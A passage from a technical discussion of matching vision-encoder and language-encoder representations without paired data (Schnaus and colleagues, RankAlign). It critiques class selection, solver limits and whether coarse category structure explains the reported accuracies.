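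They tested this solver on sets of 10 to 100 classes from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. For each size, they used the true names to compute how well the image and text distances agreed, then selected the ten sets with the best agreement. The solver did not receive the names, but the test measures how well matching works on favorable classes, not typical ones.

Accuracy was high for small sets of classes and dropped for larger ones, and most of the accurate results were for sets of fewer than 40 classes. CLIP did best at most sizes, and DINOv2's accuracy fell more sharply than the others' on CIFAR-100. Schnaus and colleagues infer that DINOv2 matches language on broad concepts, while CLIP and DeiT capture finer relations better. If they are right, the evidence of fine agreement with language would be weakest for DINOv2, which was trained only on images, whereas CLIP's training used captions and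 DeiT's used category labels, both supplied by people.

Weaker selection and a less reliable solver both contribute to the drop. Selection weakens as the sets grow, and at 100 classes there is nothing left to select. The solver also leaves a considerable gap between its best matching and the lower bound at 100 classes, so a low score there could mean that the correct matching is not optimal or that the solver never found the optimum.

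Matching may also improve when it compares the ranks of similarities rather than their exact values, as *RankAlign* (2026) does. On classes derived from the LAION web collection, it raised matching accuracy for DINOv2 from 59 to 96 percent and improved on the method of Schnaus and colleagues for four of five image encoders. For CLIP, accuracy fell from 77 to 68 percent. The classes came from image-text data, so the test benefited from some paired data before the matching began.

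### How far coarse structure could go

Matching ten everyday classes may not require the fine-grained agreement that neighbor scores measure in large galleries. CIFAR-10 consists of six animals and four vehicles. If two encoders agreed only on which classes were animals and which were vehicles, a random matching within each group would get one animal and one vehicle right on average, for an accuracy of 20 percent. CLIP's accuracy with all-mpnet-base-v2 is about the same, at 20.5 percent. DINOv2's perfect matching requires much more agreement, because only one of the 6! × 4! = 17,280 ways to match the classes within the two groups is correct. But it still only requires the encoders to agree on how broad classes such as cats, frogs and trucks are related, and doesn't test finer distinctions such as those between breeds of cat.

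CIFAR-100 is harder, with 20 groups of five classes, such as five kinds of fish or flower. Knowing only the groups would again give 20 percent accuracy on the full set. But a selected set of 20 classes could contain one class from each group, and then knowing the groups would be enough for a perfect score. Selecting the classes whose distances agree best could favor such sets, because both encoders can represent large differences between groups more easily than small differences within them. Selected ImageNet classes raise the same problem.

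Reporting how often a wrong name came from the right group would show how much of the accuracy depends on coarse structure. A more direct test would use only closely related classes, such as 20 breeds of dog. Accuracy well above the chance level of 5 percent would then have to come from differences among breeds.

Schnaus and colleagues do not expect their method to match arbitrary concepts, because some appear in text but rarely in pictures. They also warn that symmetries can leave several equally good matchings, and that computing time rules out problems much larger than 100 classes.

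The limit on the number of classes also restricts how a matching can be used. Even a correct matching of 40 classes supplies only 40 pairs for a Procrustes fit, while the smallest fit Li and colleagues describe uses 297.
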